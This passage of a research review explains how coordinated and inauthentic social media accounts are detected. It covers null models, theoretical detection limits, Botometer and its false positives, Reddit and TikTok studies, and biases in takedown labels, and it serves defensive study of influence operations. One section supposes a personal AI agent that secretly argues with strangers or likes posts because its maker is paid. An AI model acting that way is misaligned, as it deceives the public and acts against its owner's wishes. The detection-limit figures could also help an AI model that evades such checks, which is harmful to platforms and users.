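| Item virality | The rise and fall of interest in each item |

Two night-shift nurses who both post at 4 a.m. look synchronized under the first two models. The account-activity model corrects for the nurses' shared schedule, but not for a breaking story that prompts two strangers to post at the same time. The item-virality model does the reverse, and none of the four models corrects for both.

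### When a group is detectable

The second half of their reply concerns groups, with *k* coordinating accounts hidden among *n*. The analyst converts each pair's p-value, p, into the score −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for independent pairs and is about 2 when p is 0.05. In a square table of these scores, with one row and one column per account, the hidden group forms a *k*-by-*k* block of raised scores. The average score inside the block is the *signal strength*, μ. Under the distribution they assume, about 10% of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.01 when μ is 1 and about 3% do when μ is 0.3, compared with 1% of independent pairs.

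Statisticians know this as the planted-submatrix problem, and have worked out when a solution exists. The analyst doesn't know which rows belong to the block. The more possible groups there are, the more likely it is that some innocent group has a high total by luck, and the stronger the true signal must be to stand out. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä adapt the known results and derive two boundaries:

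- Detection is *impossible* if μ is below √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) or √2 × n/k², whichever is smaller.
- Detection is *easy* if μ is above √n / (k − 1) or √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)), whichever is smaller.

For 100 coordinating accounts among 10,000, n/k is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.605. For the lower boundary, the first formula gives √(9.21/99), or about 0.305, and its alternative gives 1.41, so the boundary is about 0.305. For the upper boundary, the two expressions give 100/99, or about 1.01, and 1.43, so detection is easy above about 1.01.

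| Accounts searched (n) | Size of group (k) | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.809 | 5.26 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.305 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.198 | 0.355 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.431 | 10.1 |

Small groups, such as a handful of careful personas, are much harder to find than large ones. The number of accounts searched also matters, since looking for the same 100 accounts among a million instead of 10,000 raises the upper boundary tenfold. This is a mathematical reason to start from a lead, as platform investigators do.

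"Impossible" means that for every conceivable test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is at least 0.34. A test at that limit would be better than guessing but too unreliable to support an accusation. Detection is "hard" between the boundaries because the two fast tests that Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä consider both fail there. In the worked example, an exhaustive search of every possible group would work for μ above about 0.43, but the number of possible groups has 242 digits. Nobody has proved whether any test works between 0.305 and 0.43. "Easy" refers only to detecting that a group exists, and naming its members is at least as difficult.

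Combining several kinds of action can make weaker coordination detectable. If a group coordinates equally strongly in *M* kinds of action and the scores are independent, adding the scores divides every boundary by √M. With four kinds, the boundaries in the worked example fall to about 0.15 and 0.51. A group with a signal of 0.25 in each of reposts, links, hashtags and mentions would be undetectable in any one of them, but would fall in the hard range when the analyst combined all four.

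Pooling helps less than this in real operations. The formula assumes that every pair of accounts can be compared on every kind of action, but in the operations that Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä examined, the typical pair could be compared on only 1.34 of the seven kinds. Different parts of an operation also tend to do different things, so adding up the scores dilutes the strongest signal with weaker ones. Pooling made an operation easy to detect only when at least one kind of action was already enough to detect it easily.

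### Results on 26 operations

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä applied this to 26 operations for which researchers have control accounts and lists of the accounts that a platform attributed to the operation. They examined 199 cases, each pairing one operation with either one of seven kinds of action or all seven combined. Between 36% and 84% of the cases were easy, depending on the null model.

| Null model | Easy cases | Median F1 over single kinds of action |
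|---|---|---|
| Uniform by action type | 84% | 0.36 |
| Uniform by account | 81% | 0.40 |
| Account activity | 54% | 0.24 |
| Item virality | 36% | 0.18 |

The F1 scores come from a *spectral method*, which uses the leading eigenvector of the table of scores to pick out accounts that score highly with one another. Its best result was a median F1 of 0.62, for reposts of the same post under the uniform-by-account model. If precision and recall were equal, 38% of the flagged accounts would be false positives and 38% of the operation's accounts would be missed. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä also helped the method by giving it the number of labeled accounts to look for, which an investigator with a new operation would have to guess.

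The theory correctly predicted where the method would fail. Median F1 was at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible cases, whichever null model was used. But μ was calculated from the labels, so an investigator can't tell in advance which kind of case a new operation is. The boundaries between the cases are more useful for judging which signals would have been too weak for a given search to detect.

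The crudest null models recover the operations best, even though they count daily habits as synchrony and so make the control accounts look more synchronized than they should. They work because the operations' accounts in this data have different posting rhythms from the controls. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that this partly reflects how researchers and platforms assembled the data, since accounts that imitated ordinary rhythms may never have been caught. The strict item-virality model has trouble with the many links in this data that only two accounts shared. If each account posted the link once, the model redraws their posting times from those same two times, so the redrawn times can never be further apart than the real ones. As a result, the model cannot identify the pair as unusual, however close together they posted.

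The results also support the objection to clustering. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä ran a second method that searches for the densest group without being given its size, and checked whether that group was denser than those found after randomly shuffling the scores. Depending on the null model, it was significantly denser in 181 to 192 of the 199 cases. But the group contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection of the same size probably would in only 84 to 143 of them, and this is a weak test. When they applied the spectral method to all kinds of action pooled together, most of the accounts it picked were controls, with a median precision between 0.04 and 0.22.

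### Twenty methods compared

A few months earlier, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) had run 20 methods on the same 26 operations in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. They ranked the methods from 1 to 20 on each operation and averaged each method's ranks, so a lower average is better. The main measure was *weighted precision*, which rewards large, pure clusters and gives no credit for clusters of one account.

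| Method (number of versions) | What links two accounts | Average rank, weighted precision | Average rank, all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-aware, four kinds of action together (1) | The same action, counted for less as the delay grows | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Time-aware, one kind of action (4) | As above | 5.85 to 9.54 | 5.67 to 10.37 |
| Synchronized actions (6) | The same mention, hashtag or link within five minutes | 3.38 to 13.04 | 4.74 to 12.81 |
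| BLOC (1) | Similar sequences of actions and pauses | 8.23 | 7.06 |
| Rapid reposts (3) | One reposts the other within 10, 30 or 60 seconds | 11.08 to 13.65 | 10.56 to 12.87 |
| Text similarity (1) | Nearly the same wording | 12.19 | 10.53 |
| AMDN-HAGE (2) | Patterns of influence learned by a neural network | 12.96 to 13.23 | 11.78 to 11.92 |
| Hashtag sequences (1) | The same hashtags in the same order | 13.35 | 12.94 |
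| Shared reposts (1) | The same reposts within a week | 15.35 | 15.04 |

The new method that Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues propose in the same paper scores highest on weighted precision, a measure they also devised. Across all six measures, an older method that looks for synchronized mentions ranks first. Both margins are small, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

Differences within a single method are more informative. The synchronized-actions method ranks 3.38 when it traces mentions and 9.96 when it traces links, with the same five-minute window and clustering. For this method, at least, the choice of trace matters as much as the choice between most of the rival methods. An investigator would need to know beforehand which trace an operation will leave. The new method reduces this problem by keeping reposts, hashtags, mentions and links in separate layers and clustering all four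 together.

It also replaces the time window with a weight that falls gradually as the delay between two accounts' actions grows. Each shared action adds e^(−βΔt)/(n − 1) to the link between the two accounts, where Δt is the delay and n is the number of accounts that took the same action. For the same delay, an action that only two accounts took therefore adds a thousand times as much as one that 1,001 took. The constant β sets how quickly the weight falls. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues choose the value that gives the highest modularity, which can be high even for random graphs. They acknowledge this weakness, and three of the four wrote the 2026 paper that tries to do without such scores.

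Several methods in the benchmark achieved very high precision by returning tiny clusters, sometimes of a single account, so precision alone is a poor measure of performance.

The spectral method from 2026 has a higher F1 score than all 20 methods in the benchmark, whose best median was 0.39. The comparison is only approximate because both results relied on some information from the labels. For methods that return many clusters, the benchmark used the labels to pick the cluster that best matched the operation, while the spectral method was given the group's size.

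### Coordination on TikTok

Nearly all of this research used Twitter, where a shared link or repost is easy to recognize. On TikTok, reposts are hard to observe, few people post links, and the content is mainly video and sound. Two users can upload the same clip with different crops, captions or soundtracks, and copying other people's videos is normal there.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the standard method to about 793,000 videos that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024 about the US election. Several traces of coordination used on Twitter also applied to TikTok, including identical hashtag sequences, similar captions and synchronized posting. The clusters of accounts contained near-identical usernames, repeated AI-generated voiceovers, and split-screen videos that carried the same message across accounts.

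Other traces did not produce suspicious-looking clusters, including similar speech transcripts, replies, and the use of Duet and Stitch, TikTok's tools for combining one's own video with somebody else's. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues attribute this to TikTok users routinely remixing each other's work for fun. TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts they found suspicious. This could mean that enforcement was weak, as they conclude, or that some of the accounts were innocent.

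Sound is the most interesting trace of coordination and the most likely to mislead. In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) collected 24,463 videos with German party hashtags from the two weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election and built a separate network layer for each kind of similarity.

| Layer | How they matched videos | Accounts linked |
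|---|---|---|
| Music | The same sound identifier from TikTok | 5,049 |
| Hashtags | The same sequence | 1,240 |
| Description | Identical text | 554 |
| Speech, partial match | One transcript roughly contained in the other | 480 |
| Images | Similar frames, sampled every three seconds | 425 |
| Speech, full match | Nearly identical transcripts | 186 |
| Links | The same full web address | 13 |

About half of the users shared a sound identifier with another user, but much of this overlap occurs because TikTok recommends popular sounds to people who are making a video. Matching identifiers also misses real copies, because a clip gets a new one when a user downloads it and uploads it again. Roughly 70% of the links based on full transcripts did not appear among the links based on shared sounds. But TikTok supplied transcripts for fewer than a quarter of the videos. The image comparison missed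 copies that users had zoomed or reframed, and it matched unrelated videos because both had long stretches of black screen.

One large cluster formed around the song "L'amour Toujours", which had become popular with the German far right. In May 2024, a video of people in a bar shouting racist slogans to it caused a national scandal. The accounts in the cluster supported the same party and posted similar, easily made videos. They look coordinated by the standard method, but they stayed active after the election and showed no clear signs of automation. Wohlert and colleagues think the song may simply have been a rallying point. A smaller cluster on the left formed in much the same way around an anti-Nazi track.

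Other clusters looked more contrived, with account names that all began with the same word or combined a woman's first name with a string of numbers. Most of these accounts posted talk show clips with slanted captions and stopped posting after the vote. Repetition was more useful than timing for identifying them, since similar videos often appeared over a longer period and timing therefore revealed little.

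Wohlert and colleagues chose their settings in a somewhat circular way. For each layer, they tried several filters and kept the one that gave the most coherent and interpretable groups. This is sensible for exploring a new platform, but it doesn't show how often such groups would appear among people with no connection.

### What a cluster shows about organization and intent

When the standard method flags a cluster of accounts, it shows that they behaved alike. If the analyst has also tested the cluster against a null model, the result shows that the accounts behaved more alike than that model predicts by chance. They are then unlikely to have acted independently, but several explanations remain. The accounts may belong to an open campaign, such as a union or a fan club, or one office may run them all. Their owners may also be copying each other or reacting to something that the null model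 left out.

Claims that separate groups work together need a comparison with ordinary users, because people who argue about the same war use the same hashtags whether or not anyone pays them. In 2023, Luceri and colleagues found hints that operations run by different states might be collaborating. Pantè, Luceri and others re-examined such claims in 2025 with ordinary accounts as controls and found no statistical evidence for them, according to Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä.

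A tighter cluster is not necessarily more organized. Panayiotou and colleagues found groups almost entirely of campaign accounts whose members rarely reposted the same thing twice within a time window, and they caution that tightly knit groups may include ordinary users. In a successful campaign, some of the most enthusiastic reposting may come from people who believe the message and don't know who wrote it.

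Posting through the same software can be evidence that accounts are under common control. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* links accounts this way, and reports groups that used a bot platform or posted in sync through the same scheduling service. Shared opinions are less likely to explain why accounts use the same obscure tool than why they use the same hashtag, but a popular app links unrelated people.

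Intent is even harder to determine. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish manipulation from a grassroots movement and that a human analyst has to review the accounts. In one of the German clusters, such a review found the same person on several accounts whose personal, vlog-style videos made them seem to belong to separate, ordinary people.

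## How inauthentic accounts are identified

Accounts can be coordinated without being inauthentic. "Inauthentic" also has at least four meanings, and an account can be inauthentic in one sense but genuine in the others.

| Sense | What the account misrepresents | What public data can show | What usually takes private records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | That a person is doing the posting | Posting rate, timing and repetition | Login and device records |
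| False identity | Who is behind the account | Copied photos, contradictory details | Connections, phone numbers and devices shared with other accounts |
| Hidden payment or direction | Why the person is posting | Identical wording, at most a hint | Payments and instructions, often held outside the platform |
| Faked popularity | How many people care | Sudden jumps in followers, the same accounts liking everything | Who controls the accounts that follow and like |

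The Internet Research Agency's staff were real people who used false identities. The Arizona teenagers whom Turning Point Action hired were also real people, and they hid who was paying them. A program that posts earthquake warnings is automated but does not deceive anyone.

Hidden payment is probably the hardest for outsiders to see. Even the platform may have no record of it if a campaign pays by bank transfer and gives instructions in a private chat. A classifier probably could not have found the payments in Arizona.

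Coordination is a poor indicator of whether accounts are automated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found little or no correlation between the two.

### How a bot score works

Automation leaves more public traces than the other three, and researchers have studied it for longer. They call an account a *social bot* if software controls it at least in part. The best-known detector is Botometer, a public tool for Twitter that Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media launched in 2014. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, explain how its fourth version scored an account:

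1. It fetched the account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mentioned it.
2. It turned these into more than 1,000 numbers, called *features*. They described the profile (such as the account's age), its friends and network, the timing of its posts, its language (such as the number of verbs) and its sentiment.
3. It passed the features to a *random forest*, a large set of decision rules learned from accounts that already had a "bot" or "human" label. Each rule used some of the features and voted for one of the two.
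4. It turned the votes into a score between 0 and 1. The fourth version used a separate forest for each type of bot and combined the results.

In the simplest case, with one forest, an account scores 0.7 if 70 of 100 rules vote "bot". This means the account looks more like the bots in the training data than an account with a score of 0.3 does. It does not mean that there is a 70% chance the account is a bot, or that software writes 70% of its posts. The developers changed the website's scale to run from 0 to 5 because so many users read the score as a probability.

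Turning a score into a probability requires an assumption about how common bots are. An account whose behavior is four times as common among bots as among people has an 80% chance of being a bot if half of all accounts are bots, but only a 41% chance if 15% are. Alongside its score, Botometer offered a Complete Automation Probability, which assumed 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that this 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

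The training labels had problems too. The developers concede that researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot to check labels against. Nearly half of the roughly 37,600 bots in the fourth version's training data came from one collection of spam bots, while the two collections named for political bots and astroturfing (fake grassroots support) supplied only 567. The human examples included 5,918 celebrities.

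Botometer reached an AUC of 0.99, close to a perfect ranking, when tested on accounts from the same collections as its training data. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another, and the AUC was much lower in many of these pairings.

### The dispute over false positives

A simple way to test a bot detector is to run it on accounts known to belong to people. In April 2018, with the usual threshold of 0.5, Botometer marked 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots, according to Gallwitz and Kreil. A year later the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added these accounts to the training data as humans. But in May 2019 the tool flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61% of the bots in a collection from Botwiki, a directory of openly automated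 accounts.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, spent three months tracking the scores that the bot classifier Botometer gave to 4,134 Twitter accounts already known to be bots or humans. They found the scores imprecise, especially for accounts in German rather than English.

Lists of famous people don't show how Botometer classifies typical users, so Gallwitz and Kreil inspected accounts it had flagged in two realistic settings. They used their own repeat of a study of German parties' Twitter followers and a published study of tweets about vaccines, for which the researchers shared their data.

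| Setting | Accounts scored | Flagged as bots | Inspected by hand | Judged automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 521,991 | 270,572 | 109 | 0 |
| Accounts that tweeted about vaccines | 5,124,906 | 197,971 | 121 | 5 |

The original German study put the share of bots at 9.9% in 2017, and the 2019 repeat put it at 52% with the same threshold. More than a fifth of the inspected accounts had tweeted only once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet scored close to the maximum. The supposed vaccine bots included the accounts of a pediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization. One of the five automated accounts belonged to a hospital doctor who used a service to tweet about hospital topics.

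This is strong evidence that Botometer's precision was very low in both settings. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled the sorted list of flagged accounts at fixed intervals, so they could not have picked out the worst errors. Their estimate that the German parties had no bot followers is less certain. They found no bots among 109 accounts, but up to about 3% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, could still be bots. They did not inspect the accounts that scored as human, and a person reading through a timeline might not recognize a convincing bot.

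Critics also object that researchers can get almost any percentage of bots by moving the threshold. An example in the developers' own tutorial supports this objection. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple's shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 the order was reversed.

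In the same tutorial, the developers accuse some critics of picking small groups of accounts with high error rates to argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist. They accept that Botometer struggles with inactive accounts, languages other than English and new kinds of behavior. They advise researchers to label a sample by hand before choosing a threshold, and to compare the scores of large groups instead of judging single accounts.

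The charge of cherry-picking does not apply to the two inspections, though it may apply to the lists of laureates and journalists. The advice to label a sample is sound. Comparing groups is reliable only if the errors affect both equally, and a group with more newcomers will look more automated even if it contains no bots.

Botometer no longer scores accounts from live data. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company ended the free data access the tool relied on. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports that public checks stopped by early July. Botometer's successor, Botometer X, returns stored scores based on data from before June 2023, according to the notes for the Observatory on Social Media's *botometer* software. These notes date the new programming interface to June 2024, while Elmas dates the revival to September. Users can get new scores if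 they supply the data themselves, according to the catalog entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. A stored score cannot reflect anything an account has done in the past three years, including a change of owner.

### When people suspect a bot

Botometer's logs also recorded which accounts its users suspected. Elmas examined the logs from September 2020 to June 2023 and removed bulk queries by researchers and scripts. This left about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts, 85% of which were checked only once.

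Most of the accounts that people checked with Botometer differed from the popular picture of a bot. Their median age was nearly four years, compared with two for Twitter accounts in general, and they had a median of 591 followers, compared with 154. Names ending in a long string of digits, supposedly a sign of a bot, were about as common among them (9.6%) as among other accounts (8.8%). People disproportionately checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions. They rarely checked fans of Korean pop groups, although these fans post a lot, repeat themselves and use pseudonyms, perhaps because Botometer's mostly English-speaking users seldom came across them.

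People tended to suspect accounts when those accounts were active. The accounts appeared in a 1% sample of tweets on 24% of the days when someone first checked them, compared with 16.5% of randomly chosen days. On 1,859 occasions, at least five people checked the same account on the same day. The largest group, 217 people, checked Elon Musk's account in August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over how many bots it had.

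The median Botometer score of a checked account was 0.35, and only one in six scored 0.8 or more. Crowds agreed with Botometer more than individuals did, since the accounts they checked had a median score of 0.63. By August 2026, X had suspended 22% of those accounts, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. This suggests that crowds notice something real, but it may not be automation. Platforms also suspend people for abuse, and the users who checked an account may have reported it too.

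Botometer's users could also tell the developers what they thought an account was, and 5,710 did. Some of their reasons for answering "bot" or "cyborg" (a partly automated account) were relevant, such as the posting rate or links to similar accounts. But 29% of the explanations for "cyborg" mentioned political content, which is not evidence of automation. For "human", 88% of the explanations relied on claims about identity, such as "this is my account" or "I know her".

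### Learning from sequences of actions

Botometer reduced an account's history mainly to totals and averages. A newer approach looks at what the user does next in each situation. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) applied this approach to 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of them to the Internet Research Agency, and the other 11,965 served as controls.

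One method describes each user by a *policy*, a table of how likely the user is to take each of six actions in each of 12 situations. The actions are waiting, starting a thread, commenting on a thread, replying in agreement, replying in disagreement and replying neutrally. One of the situations is having just received a reply that disagrees. A random forest uses the resulting 72 numbers per user to distinguish inauthentic accounts from genuine ones.

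The simplest way to fill in the table is to count what the user did. Schneider and colleagues also tried two learning methods. The more successful one, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a simulated user until a second program can no longer distinguish its actions from the real user's. As a baseline, they gave the classifier a numerical summary of each user's text. The results below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the labeled accounts and the controls.

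| Actions available | Counting | GAIL | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4% | 88.9% | 74.2% |
| First 50 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 93.9% | 94.9% | 91.2% |

Behavior helps most when an account has little history. The labeled accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while ordinary newcomers usually began by replying to somebody. With a full history, behavior's advantage over text is under four points, and counting does almost as well as GAIL. The behavioral method still uses some text, because a language model classifies replies by whether they agree.

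These figures come from balanced samples of about 99 labeled accounts and 99 controls. Influence accounts are far rarer on Reddit as a whole, so precision would be much lower there. The labeled accounts also all belonged to one operation. A publicist who starts many threads and rarely replies to anyone might look much like these accounts.

The classifier consistently classified three of the labeled accounts as ordinary users. They behaved like ordinary users, and Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of state sponsorship in what the accounts posted. Reddit may have had private evidence against them, or it may have been wrong. All three count as classifier errors in the test, whether or not Reddit was right.

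The app that an account posts through is another behavioral trace, and Twitter used to attach the app's name to every tweet. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* used these names to study 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. Its method uses counts rather than learned sequences. For each account, it finds how many kinds of behavior link that account to the same other account more strongly than chance would explain.

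The baseline used hashtags, links, reposted users, reposted posts and timing. On 26 operations with control accounts, its median AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Adding the apps used to post raised the median to 0.64 and improved the result for every operation except the Cuban one. The method still ranks an ordinary account above an operation's account about a third of the time. Outsiders can no longer use it on new posts because X has removed the app names from its data.

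### People and programs compared

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and software detect bots that adapt. The bots used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behavior according to rewards. Over five days, 80 bots promoted four political and scientific messages on an experimental social network. The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States, of whom 86 took an active part, and asked them each day which accounts they suspected were bots.

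Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants did not measurably improve over the five days, but nobody told them whether they had been right. Agreement between several people was informative, as in the Botometer logs. Of the accounts that only one person reported, 47% were bots, compared with six of the seven that exactly four people reported.

Detectors trained only on older bots also did poorly. One had the highest F1 of the group, 0.678, because it labeled every account a bot. Its precision was 0.513, so about half the test accounts must have been bots, compared with 80 of the 305 accounts on the network. All the precision figures would be lower if the test had a smaller, more realistic share of bots.

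The researchers then retrained the detectors on part of the experiment's own data and tried several ways of combining them with the human reports.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports, weighted by each person's accuracy | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| Best single AI detector | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| AI detectors combined by weighted average | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
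| The same, with human reports added | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Adding human reports to the weighted average improved precision and left recall unchanged. In a sample with 80 bots, both versions would find about 54, but the one with human reports would wrongly flag 8 people instead of 11. La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1, 0.801, for a different way of combining the votes. But they give its precision as 0.741 and its recall as 0.746, and F1 cannot be higher than both. Those two figures imply an F1 of about 0.743, which is no better than the best single detector.

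The human and AI judgments agreed only slightly more often than chance, so combining them can correct some of the errors in each. However, the weights for the human reports were based on who had been right in the same experiment. A platform would have to estimate those weights by auditing its users' past reports.

### A dissident and a personal agent

A woman opens an account under an invented name to report arrests in her city. Only the name is false, since she writes every post herself, takes no money and has no fake followers.

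The methods above could easily count against her. Botometer gave new accounts high bot scores and was less reliable outside English. If she mostly starts threads and avoids conversations for her safety, her account resembles the Reddit accounts. People usually persuade others that an account is human by saying who owns it, which she cannot do safely. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) should not apply to her, since she runs only one account.

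The second case is a man who connects a personal AI agent, a program that acts on his behalf, to his own account, where it writes and publishes posts under his real name. The account is automated but has no false identity. If he reads and approves each post, the agent's role is much like a speechwriter's. If it argues with strangers while he sleeps, they may reasonably feel deceived, because they think a person is reading their answers. None of the four senses quite covers this mistaken belief about his attention.

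Automation is therefore a poor test for influence operations. The hospital doctor in the vaccine study had already automated some of his tweets, and a bot detector that flags such accounts correctly detects automation but has not found an operation. Coordination networks could also wrongly flag thousands of strangers who use the same agent, because their posts may share wording, timing and an app even though nobody is directing them.

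Meta's current definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) requires false identities, so it doesn't cover a single automated agent that posts openly for its owner. It would cover an agent running ten accounts with invented names, and would still cover those accounts if the owner wrote every post himself. The definitions from Twitter, Reddit and TikTok that Mannocci and colleagues collected don't depend on automation either, but they date from before such agents were common. TikTok's is probably broad enough to cover a group of undisclosed agents that campaign together. Platforms also have separate rules on spam and automated access, which an agent could break without using a false identity.

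An account's activity can also be inauthentic when its owner has given an app access to it. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* describes a family of online games, RoundYearFun, that ask for access to a player's Twitter account. When the researchers connected a test account, the game made it follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying them. If an ordinary player connected an account, the account and its owner would both be real, but the likes would still create fake popularity. A personal agent with the same access could do this by mistake or because someone pays its maker, and the public data would look the same as if the owner had chosen to like the posts.

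## Can takedown labels validate a classifier?

Researchers usually test a classifier for influence operations by comparing its output with a platform's list of removed accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, call such lists incomplete and biased toward what platforms already detect. If they are right, the tests may be circular:

1. A platform labels the accounts that its own methods catch, and some of those labels may be wrong.
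2. Researchers train their classifiers on these labels and test them on more of the same.
3. A classifier therefore scores well if it agrees with the platform, whether or not the platform was right.
4. So a high score is poor evidence about operations that the platform missed or accounts that it wrongly included.

### How circular are the tests?

Platforms label only what they detect. Schneider and colleagues warn that Reddit's list of Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts reflects the company's internal methods and may favor tactics that are easy to identify automatically.

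The argument is weaker if the platform and the classifier used different evidence. Suppose Twitter identified a network from shared devices, and a researcher's classifier picks out the same accounts from their posting times. The agreement supports both, because posting times played no part in the label. But platforms rarely disclose which evidence they used for which account, and they rely partly on repeated content and other traces that outsiders also measure, so an outsider can't tell how much of the agreement is independent.

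Some studies depend on the platform's decisions at every step. In June 2020, Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it linked to the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) searched for accounts that had replaced them. They picked 13 live accounts that resembled the removed ones and had interacted with them, then collected 7,973 newly created accounts from among their followers and friends. Twitter later suspended 2,454 of these, and the researchers assumed that those had belonged to the operation. Their text classifier, trained on accounts from the takedown, had an F1 of 0.88 on other accounts from the takedown and 0.71 on the suspended ones.

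However, Twitter also suspends accounts for spam, hacking and abuse, so a suspension does not show that an account worked for the AKP. The classifier assigned 79% of the suspended accounts to the operation, but it also assigned 77% of the accounts that Twitter had not suspended. Either most of the collected accounts belonged to the operation, or the classifier was recognizing people who support the AKP. The reported figures also imply that the classifier flagged roughly 30% of the accounts collected as ordinary Turkish users.

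A harder test uses operations absent from the classifier's training data. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, classified the daily activity of whole groups, using ten campaigns from Twitter's archive. F1 fell from 0.98 on later activity from campaigns in the training data to 0.71 on new campaigns, mainly because false positives increased. Their control groups included members of the US Congress, British members of Parliament and academics, who coordinate openly. These groups are a more realistic comparison than random users. But the researchers considered the politicians' activity legitimate partly because Twitter had verified many of the accounts and had not suspended them, so the controls also depended on Twitter's judgment.

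A classifier trained on one company's labels can also be tested against another company's. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, trained models on four operations that Twitter had labeled, with no training labels from Reddit, and tested them on Reddit's list of IRA accounts. The models used only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. They ranked the IRA accounts above ordinary Reddit accounts with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94. Classifiers that relied on content fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 across the two.

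This result is hard to explain if the models had learned only Twitter's habits. But most of the transfer came from the hours when accounts were active. A second operation kept the same working hours as the IRA, and a model trained on one operation sometimes ranked another above the one it was trained on. An ordinary person with the same schedule might also get a high score. The two lists may not be fully independent, since platforms exchange leads. Both lists also leave out any operation that both companies missed.

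The circularity argument therefore overstates the problem for accounts on the lists, because agreement across companies and kinds of evidence gives some support to their labels. The argument still holds for operations that no platform has found.

### The 26 campaigns and their control accounts

*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides the main public dataset. The dataset covers 26 campaigns that Twitter attributed to 16 state actors, with about 15,400 operation accounts and 303,000 control accounts. Researchers still use it as a benchmark, as in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, although none of the campaign data is later than 2020.

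Seckin and colleagues chose control accounts by topic and date. If an operation account used the hashtag #election on September 10, 2019, they looked for other accounts that used it on the same day. They collected up to 100 of each control account's posts from that date. They did this separately for each campaign, which produced very different mixtures.

| Campaign | Operation accounts | Control accounts | Posts per operation account | Posts per control account | Operation's share of accounts |
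|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and the UAE | 240 | 370 | 895 | 40 | 39% |
| Iran, no. 4 | 2,519 | 7,612 | 101 | 40 | 25% |
| Cuba | 503 | 30,099 | 9,547 | 45 | 1.6% |
| Qatar | 29 | 19,481 | 7,595 | 41 | 0.15% |
| Russia, no. 4 | 24 | 36,533 | 2,871 | 49 | 0.07% |

The columns on posts show the most serious flaw, which Seckin and colleagues acknowledge. The operation accounts come with their full history, often covering several years, while the controls have only short extracts. In the Cuban data, a program could separate the two groups quite well by counting posts, without detecting anything about influence operations.

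Cropping also distorts tests of timing. Suppose two accounts each use a hashtag once, an hour apart. If each could have posted at any time in five years, the probability of their posting that close together by chance is about 1 in 22,000. If the data cover only one day for both, it is about 1 in 12. The same behavior therefore looks far more suspicious in a pair of operation accounts than in a pair of controls. Iannucci and colleagues give this as one possible reason why their crudest models of chance detected the operations best.

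Other flaws make classifiers look worse than they are. If a campaign used #crypto, the control accounts would include others that used it, and some of those might belong to a spammer promoting a cryptocurrency. A classifier that correctly detected the spammer's network would be marked wrong, because the dataset lists those accounts as controls.

The operation labels can also be wrong for individual posts because they cover an account's whole history. If operators hijacked an account in 2018, its original owner's posts from 2012 count as the operation's. A classifier trained on the text would then learn partly from posts by someone who had no part in the operation.

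Hashtags are also an imperfect way to match topics. Operation accounts that never used hashtags have no proper counterparts among the controls, and very popular hashtags tend to bring in unusually active people. In the median campaign, the controls used only 31% of the operation's hashtags and posted on 44% of the days when it was active. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognizing a topic or a year.

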